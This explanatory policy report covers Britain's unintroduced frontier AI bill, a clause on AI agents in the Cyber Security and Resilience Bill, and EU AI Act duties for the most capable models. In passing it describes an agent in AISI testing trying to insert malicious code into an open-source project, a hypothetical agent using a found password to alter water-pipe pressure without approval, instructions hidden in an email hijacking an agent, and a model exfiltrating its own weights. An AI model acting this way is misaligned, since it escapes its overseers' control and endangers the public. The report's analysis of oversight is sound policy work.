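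A serious disagreement between the British and American governments would be the hardest test of AISI's access. Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. If AISI keeps its access while the two governments argue over those standards, McBride's forecast will look too pessimistic.

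## The frontier AI bill promised in 2024 and never introduced

Labour first promised binding rules for frontier developers on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit and after Sunak had said he would not "rush" to regulate. Companies would have to run safety tests under independent oversight and report to the government before training any model above a set level of capability, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Labour has been in power for more than two years without introducing such a law, and in December 2026 its Business Secretary argued against having one.

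### What Labour promised in opposition

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, set out a fuller plan in February 2024. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reports that companies would have to share their test data with officials, tell the government if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and let independent overseers supervise their safety tests. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," Kyle told the BBC, in an interview quoted in National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government*. He justified the plan by pointing to social media, where he thought politicians and regulators had failed to recognise the problems.

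The Seoul commitments did not exist yet, so the voluntary code Kyle had in mind was the Bletchley testing agreement. Parliament could not simply have made that text binding, because it contained no specific duties. Ministers would have had to decide what to require, by what date and with what penalty.

They would also have had to choose between requiring companies to share test results and requiring them to give access to their models. If a company shares only its results, officials see only what it chose to measure. If it gives access to the model, AISI can run its own tests and may find something the company missed. Kyle's plan in February 2024 was mainly about results.

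Later that month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Kyle told Donelan in the Commons that the United States and the EU had already made reporting mandatory, and asked why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe". The American requirement came from an executive order by President Biden. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, six months after Kyle took office, so Kyle lost one of his two foreign precedents.

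In June 2024, during the election campaign, Kyle told a technology conference that Labour would keep the AI Safety Institute and "put it on a statutory footing" (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). An Act establishing the institute would have stopped later ministers from closing it without Parliament's agreement, even if the Act gave it no power over companies.

Labour's manifesto was less specific. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the sentence, as quoted by Computer Weekly, did not mention testing, reporting or the institute. After Labour won, the AI policy newsletter Transformer expected the law to look like a formal version of the companies' voluntary commitments.

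### The King's Speech and the narrow bill

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. This was weaker than the manifesto's promise because ministers did not name a bill. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted that neither the speech nor the official briefing notes described what the law would contain. The law firm could tell only that the government planned something far narrower than the EU's AI Act.

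That November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Officials were working on a short bill about large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing, rather than only share test results, and would have given the institute its first statutory power.

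The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether companies would have had to submit a model before release, how long testers could have kept it, or what penalty a company would have faced for refusing. The bill's effect would have depended on these details. For example, if it had required companies to submit models for testing but set no deadline, a company could have released a model before submitting it.

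### The postponement in early 2025

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that they had put it off until at least the summer. The sources said this was because ministers wanted to align themselves with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In public, the government said only that it remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals.

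Both accounts could be true. The Guardian's report fits other events that month, when Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's statement and Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name. But one of the paper's sources said there were still no firm proposals. The bill had missed its Christmas target before Trump took office, so his return cannot explain the whole delay, although ministers had known since early November that he would be president.

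The politics of a British law had changed since Kyle challenged Donelan in February 2024. At that time, Britain would have been following the United States, but a year later it would have been imposing duties on American companies just after their president had removed similar ones.

### The comprehensive bill and copyright

In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament.

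Copyright had become the most heated argument about AI in Parliament. In December 2024 the government had proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly. In spring 2025 the Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose the works they had used. The bill passed without that duty, but ministers had to promise to return to the subject.

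Combining safety and copyright in one bill made the safety measures depend on a much harder dispute. The short safety bill would have affected a handful of developers, most of which already let AISI test some of their models, whereas a copyright settlement had to satisfy whole industries with opposing interests. There was still a case for combining them, because peers might have tried to attach copyright amendments to a safety bill anyway, as they had with the data bill, and AI companies would have had one new law to follow instead of two. But if ministers had thought compulsory testing was urgent, they could have drafted a separate safety bill narrowly enough to keep copyright out.

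Kyle, who had argued for the bill since Labour was in opposition, moved to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him as Technology Secretary.

### No AI bill in the May 2026 King's Speech

The comprehensive bill was not in the King's Speech of May 2026, so it missed the session Kyle had planned it for. The government's Regulating for Growth Bill does provide for AI testing zones, which are meant to help businesses try out AI products. The zones would not oblige a developer to let AISI examine an unreleased model.

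In September 2026 the Guardian reported that the government had kept plans to compel testing before release until they lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. If so, the government let the idea drop at that point without rejecting it on its merits, and Burnham did not revive it.

### Bills from outside the government

Members of either House who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. These rarely become law without the government's support, because ministers control most of the debating time in the Commons.

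Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed when that session ended in 2026.

Holmes wanted an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps between them. His bill would have written the principles of the 2023 white paper into law and obliged ministers to make regulations requiring companies to appoint a responsible AI officer, record the third-party data used in training and accept independent audits. It covered businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, so it was much broader than the government's short bill. It dealt less directly with frontier models, because it did not require companies to give them to AISI before release.

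In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that could surpass human control. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill. They also wanted him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

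Sobel's bill and Kyle's plan address different problems. A company could comply with a ban on superintelligence and still release today's models without outside testing, and a law on testing might not stop it from building something more powerful.

### Narayan's position in autumn 2026

On 23 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in writing that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and pointed Byrne to an article he had written in The Times.

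He was more dismissive at Labour's conference that autumn, where he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In his speech of 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The two statements are compatible, because Narayan did not say in the speech what would make a law necessary. The laws and bans he listed there dealt with intimate images made by AI and children's use of social media. On frontier models, he argued that open distribution made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". He came closest to a new duty in that day's statement to Parliament, when he said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the Lords, against AI risks. An amendment on AI agents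 later addressed part of that subject.

### Whether copyright law already bans superintelligence

Narayan argued that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain because the country lacks the energy and data centres, and because copyright law already makes it illegal to build a leading language model that uses the transformer, the design behind almost all such models.

The legal argument has some basis. Developers copy enormous amounts of text and images to train a model, and British law generally requires the copyright owner's permission for this. An exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copied the open web to train a commercial model in Britain would be taking a serious legal risk.

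But John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence, so Narayan was describing how difficult and expensive it is to license very large datasets. A rich enough company could pay for the licences. The owners could sue a company that trained without permission, but Buyers thought a criminal offence unlikely. The choice of architecture makes no difference, since the law concerns the copying.

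Whether copying breaches the law also depends on where it happens. Gregor Schmid of the firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest a British court has come to testing how copyright applies to AI training. Getty alleged that Stability copied its pictures to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that claim. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. On that reasoning, a developer can train a model in America and offer it to British users without breaching the part of the law Narayan relied on.

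Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A company could lawfully train a model capable of designing a biological weapon if it licensed every document, yet lose in court over a harmless poetry generator trained on unlicensed poems. The government had proposed relaxing the rule in December 2024 and did not treat it as a safeguard against superintelligence.

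The infrastructure argument is sounder as a description of Britain today, but ministers are trying to change those conditions. Their memoranda with AI companies include cooperation on data centres.

Even if Narayan were right on both points, that would not rebut the case for the bill Labour promised. Kyle wanted to see the test results of companies whose models were already in use in Britain, and most of those companies train their models abroad. A ban on training in Britain would give AISI no new right to examine those models.

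### Burnham's guardrails and Reynolds's refusal

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be reached through the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

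Two of these guardrails closely resemble what Kyle had promised to put into British law. Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation and announced no bill on frontier AI. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His office also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

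Burnham also told the MPs that people in the AI companies had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript Byrne published. That weakens the old fear that any regulation would drive the companies away, though a company that wants global rules may still object to rules that apply only in Britain.

Six days later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law more firmly than any minister had before. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds thought a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also said that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could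 pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a regulator.

In November 2024, officials had instead expected a law to help AISI recruit more companies. The White House's intervention in September 2026 makes Reynolds's fear easier to understand. But Britain had no such law at the time, so going without one had not protected AISI either.

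Reynolds spoke just after Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become normal practice. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In November, his committee had listed the lack of statutory powers among the gaps in British oversight. By 7 December, the government had not announced a frontier AI bill or a date for one.

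### The reasons for delay

| Date | Reason | Who gave it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The proposals needed more work | The government | Substance |
| February 2025 | Britain should align with the Trump administration and stay attractive to AI companies | Unnamed Labour sources | Diplomacy and investment |
| June 2025 | Safety and copyright should go into one bill in a later session | Kyle, as reported | Substance and parliamentary time |
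| Autumn 2026 | Existing law and a lack of infrastructure already prevent superintelligence | Narayan | Substance |
| December 2026 | Britain could lose access to models and cannot act alone | Reynolds | Diplomacy |

The government's policy reasons for not introducing the bill changed each time. In early 2025 it held that the bill needed refining, by June that it was too narrow, and by autumn 2026 that a bill was unnecessary. None of these reasons was that testing models before release does not work, and ministers continued to praise AISI for doing it. The diplomatic reason was more consistent. In both 2025 and 2026, ministers reportedly or openly worried about how the US government and US companies would respond, though their concern shifted from investment to access.

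Lack of parliamentary time does little to explain why the bill was never introduced. The session that began in July 2024 lasted nearly two years, and a short bill affecting a few companies would have needed only a small part of it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, announced in the same King's Speech as the promise on frontier AI, is longer and covers far more organisations, yet it had reached the Lords by October 2026. Time became an obstacle only after ministers had added copyright to the AI bill.

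## The clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains the nearest thing Britain has to a legal power over advanced AI. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents, systems that can take actions themselves, such as running software or changing settings. Ministers could use it to make regulations for cases where an organisation may have lost control of an agent and the security of a computer system has suffered. The clause has little effect until they make those regulations. Even then, AISI would need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

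### What the bill is for

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, under which organisations that people depend on must secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulations cover large operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. A water company, for example, is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people. Those with these duties are called "regulated persons", and most are companies or public bodies.

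The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, partly to extend these duties to more organisations. It would add medium and large "managed service providers", which run other organisations' IT, and data centres above a certain size. It would also let regulators designate companies as "critical suppliers". As introduced, the bill allowed this if a company directly supplied a regulated organisation and a failure in the supplier's computer systems could cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Narayan telling MPs that size was an imperfect measure of risk and that this power could bring in smaller providers.

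A regulated organisation would have to send its regulator a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notifications. The duty would cover significant security breaches even if they had not yet disrupted a service.

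None of this depends on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) accompanied the original bill, eleven months before the clause on agents existed, so they do not explain what ministers meant by the clause.

### Earlier attempts to add AI to the bill

Opposition and backbench politicians tried to add AI to the bill before the government did. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed that incident reports should say whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way new to that sector. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that he wanted the requirement to include failures whose effects someone had prevented. In October ministers were still considering how to identify such near misses.

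Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later proposed a ban on superintelligence, sought a stronger power in an amendment for the Commons debate in June. It would have allowed regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency (Sobel, in *Alex Sobel's amendment*). In September, peers were calling for similar powers (Kelly, 2026, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

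### How the government's clause passed

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control risks". The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

By then both Houses had finished examining the bill in detail. The Commons completed its third reading on 16 June, four months before the clause existed, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A Lords committee that checks how much power bills give ministers had reported in July. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up one of its recommendations in an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. The amendment would have stopped the Secretary of State from using regulations to change the consultation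 and scrutiny rules for a code of practice under the bill.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that the Lords debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. MPs had a chance to consider the Lords amendments on 24 November, but at that stage they deal with a set of changes together and do not send a new clause back to a committee for detailed examination. The complaint therefore seems fair, particularly because the government had yet to settle the limits of the power.

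The bill had not received Royal Assent by 28 November and could not become law before 7 December, when the Lords were due to consider further changes from the Commons. The government has a Commons majority and wrote the clause itself, so any remaining disagreement between the Houses is unlikely to be about AI agents.

### What the clause allows

The clause allows regulations to give the Secretary of State functions where the compromise of a system may be due to "loss of oversight or control of an AI agent". Those functions could include appointing inspectors and requiring tests, with penalties for organisations that do not cooperate.

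The words "may be due to" matter because investigators often cannot tell at first why an agent acted as it did. After its own tests went wrong in July, AISI could not establish when the agent detected that it was dealing with real people. If ministers had to prove loss of control before sending in an inspector, they might never get the records needed to prove it.

Ministers left key definitions to the regulations, and those definitions could considerably change the clause's scope. Suppose an electricity company tells an agent to cut costs and the agent switches off equipment the company needs. The agent has followed its instructions, but the company's managers would probably say they had lost control of it. Or a hacker might trick the agent into obeying instructions hidden in an email. The company has then lost control to somebody else, and the incident looks much like an ordinary cyber-attack.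 A narrow definition could exclude either case.

Ministers must consult before making the regulations, and Parliament must then approve them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* confirms that the government plans to consult industry. The consultation gives companies and campaigners another chance to argue over the definitions. MPs and peers will have less influence, because they normally cannot amend regulations and rarely reject them.

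In his October statement, Narayan gave three examples of what ministers were considering for the regulations, any of which they could still drop. He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and to reduce risks from AI that spread from one organisation to another. He also wanted investigators to understand AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. Near-miss reporting may be the most useful of these for AISI, because an agent's failure in real use can reveal behaviour that laboratory tests missed.

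The new functions would also need cooperation across Whitehall. AISI and the culture department are already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on a plan for how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. The plan does not depend on the bill, so ministers could have a response team ready well before they have any legal power to investigate.

### An agent at a water company

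Suppose a water company in England that supplies a million people uses an AI agent to plan pump maintenance. A British software firm built the agent on a closed model from an American developer. The agent may recommend changes but needs an engineer's approval to make them. One night it finds a stored password, logs in to the control system and changes the pressure in several pipes. An engineer notices after 40 minutes and reverses the changes before any customer loses water.

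The water company is a regulated person, so it must decide whether this is an incident it has to report. The agent used a genuine password to do something it had no permission to do, and nobody hacked the company. If the incident counts as significant, the company has 24 hours to notify its regulator and 72 hours to send the full report. In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate does the regulator's work on behalf of the environment secretary. Under the bill as introduced, the company could be fined up to £17 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the most serious breaches of its duties.

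If the engineer had stopped the agent before it changed anything, the incident might not meet the test for a report. Near-miss reporting could cover such cases.

The duty to report comes from the main part of the bill and would apply even without the clause on agents. The clause would also allow the Secretary of State to investigate. Once regulations were in force, inspectors might visit the water company, ask for the agent's logs and require a test of whether the agent would do the same thing again. Today the government could ask for such a test, but it has no power designed for this kind of failure.

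If the software firm is contracted to run the agent inside the water company's systems as a continuing service, and is large enough, it may be a managed service provider with its own duty to report. If it only sold the software for the water company to run, it probably has no such duty.

The American developer has no automatic duty to report, although its model made the decision. It may not know about the incident, because the water company's contract is with the software firm. The water company could ask the developer for help, and a developer worried about its reputation would probably agree. To compel the developer, the government would need to make it a regulated person or write regulations that also cover companies that are not regulated persons.

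### Whether foreign developers come within its scope

The government describes the clause narrowly, as a way to understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. On this view, the powers are meant to protect essential services, so they would apply to a water company and perhaps its software firm, but not to most AI developers.

Smith interprets the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model or built on its open-weight model.

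This is possible for the developer of a closed model. If a water company depended on a model running on the developer's computers, a failure there could disrupt the water supply, and a regulator might have grounds to designate the developer. In the example above, the developer supplies the software firm, so the regulator would also have to show that this counted as direct supply to a regulated organisation. That would be easier if the software firm were a managed service provider.

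The argument is weaker for open-weight models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer's systems fail, so a failure at the developer seems unlikely to cause the disruption that designation requires. The developer may also have no contract with the company and no British office, which would make a fine difficult to collect.

A regulator could still designate an AI developer if the clause on agents were removed, because the bill provided for designation before the clause was added. The clause could make designation more burdensome by adding inspections and tests after a loss of control. The extra burden depends on regulations that nobody has written, so Smith's claim that the state "will be able to regulate" the technology is premature. But the narrow account of the clause is not reliable either, because a later government could use the same clause to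 write broader regulations.

Smith also fears that regulation would delay British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11 per cent in the EU. These figures are a reason for caution, but they are little evidence of the clause's likely effect, since the British delays happened without it. A developer would probably care more about whether it might become a critical supplier. Ministers could reduce that uncertainty by stating in the regulations when a model's developer is covered.

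### No right to test before release

The clause applies only after a system's security has been impaired, which is too late for pre-release testing. If it had been in force on 1 September 2026, it would not have helped AISI obtain Claude Mythos 5.1, because no regulated service had reported a loss of control involving that model.

The clause would also not cover some failures after release. In AISI's July incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project run by volunteers. Open-source projects are not normally regulated persons, so the clause would probably not have applied unless the code had reached a regulated service. The clause also does not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since that person could misuse the model without compromising any computer system.

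On the broadest reading, a regulator could designate a developer as a critical supplier and then require continuing security work, including tests of new versions. That might sometimes give officials information about a model before its public release. But these requirements would be meant to keep the developer's service to the water company secure, so they would be a weak legal basis for demanding a new model in order to test its knowledge of virology. The regulator also could not designate a developer if no essential service relied on its models.

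## What the EU requires of developers of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any company that offers a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU, wherever the company is based. These duties depend mainly on how powerful the model is, and they apply even if no water company or other essential service uses it. The EU Code, which is voluntary, sets out one detailed way to meet them. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

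### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has reached this level if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would pass that total after 29 days. (These figures are invented.)

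A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this limit or learning that a model will pass it, which can happen well before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit. That power matters more as training becomes more efficient, because a company may be able to match an older frontier model with much less computation.

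In July 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and almost certainly exceed the limit too. Newer models had to comply before these three, which were all released before August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before that month into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

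### The binding duties and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cyber security. Developers of all general-purpose models also have duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

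The Act does not require a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. Article 55 also leaves open what counts as an adequate evaluation and how many days "undue delay" allows.

The Code fills in that detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. For companies that do sign, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory that ignores the Code risks an investigation into whether it has broken the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and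 colleagues, 2025) states at the start of its safety and security chapter.

### From the framework to the decision to release

Under that chapter, a signatory begins by writing a safety framework. The framework must describe the points in development at which the company will run quick checks, the risk levels it uses to decide whether to go ahead, and the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate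 and whether staff have followed it.

Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always examine loss of control over the model, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk could cause harm. A company whose framework left out biological weapons would breach the Code, though it would arguably have satisfied the Seoul commitments.

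For each risk, the company must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", and using a word permits the vagueness that SaferAI criticised in companies' frameworks.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users can get around safeguards. In the invented study of novices and biological weapons, the model raised scores by 18 points with its safeguards on. The threshold was 20 points, and the result had a margin of error of five points. A signatory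 with that result would have to justify a safety margin of two points. But the company sets the tiers, so it could have chosen a threshold of 30 if it was able to defend that number to the AI Office.

If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must not continue with development, release or use until it has dealt with the problem. If necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, which the Seoul signatories did not promise to do.

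### Outside evaluators and security

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that the signatory has already shown to be safe. The second applies if the signatory searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In both cases it must justify the omission to the AI Office. The second exception is easier to abuse, since a company could set a testing period so short that few evaluators would accept it.

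After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. AISI gets versions with fewer safeguards only when a developer agrees. The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

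A signatory must specify which attackers its security measures aim to keep out, including criminals and insiders, and must protect the model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

The company puts its results into a "Model Report" for the AI Office. The report must include:

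- a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality;
- how the company has used the model, including to develop other models;
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

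This is much more than AISI is entitled to see. However, the company only has to deliver the report by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore have no time to object before the public starts using the model. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could become important if the US government restricts what American developers tell foreign officials.

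A signatory must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. It publishes only a summary of the framework and the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The chapter's overall sequence of thresholds, tests and a decision to stop closely resembles that of the Seoul commitments, but its recitals and ten commitments do not mention the Seoul commitments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chapter's lead drafters, had said in 2024 that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul promises.

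### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cyber-security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
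| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

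### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. Eight of them had also made the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM. The other thirteen were Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. Many of these are small, and the safety chapter matters only to the few companies making the most advanced models.

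xAI signed the safety chapter alone, so it must find another way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. It remains subject to the Act but, unlike the signatories, could not expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are not on the list either.

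Eleven of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed no part of the Code. They include Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and all three Chinese companies.

### The Commission's power to examine a model

The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may do this to check compliance if the information it demanded from the company is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must explain its reasons and set a deadline.

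This power began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office could only "engage informally", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm WSGR says the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

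The Commission had not announced any compulsory evaluation by early December 2026. It prefers to begin with informal talks with developers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these fail, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, obtained Mythos 5 through talks, not through a compulsory evaluation.

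The Commission may also lack the staff to evaluate many models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

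The EU's simplification package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, kept the duties on systemic-risk models and did not delay their enforcement. Its main aim for AI was to postpone separate rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The Commission also proposed concentrating more supervision in Brussels. The AI Office now supervises products that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model behind it.

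### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that one.

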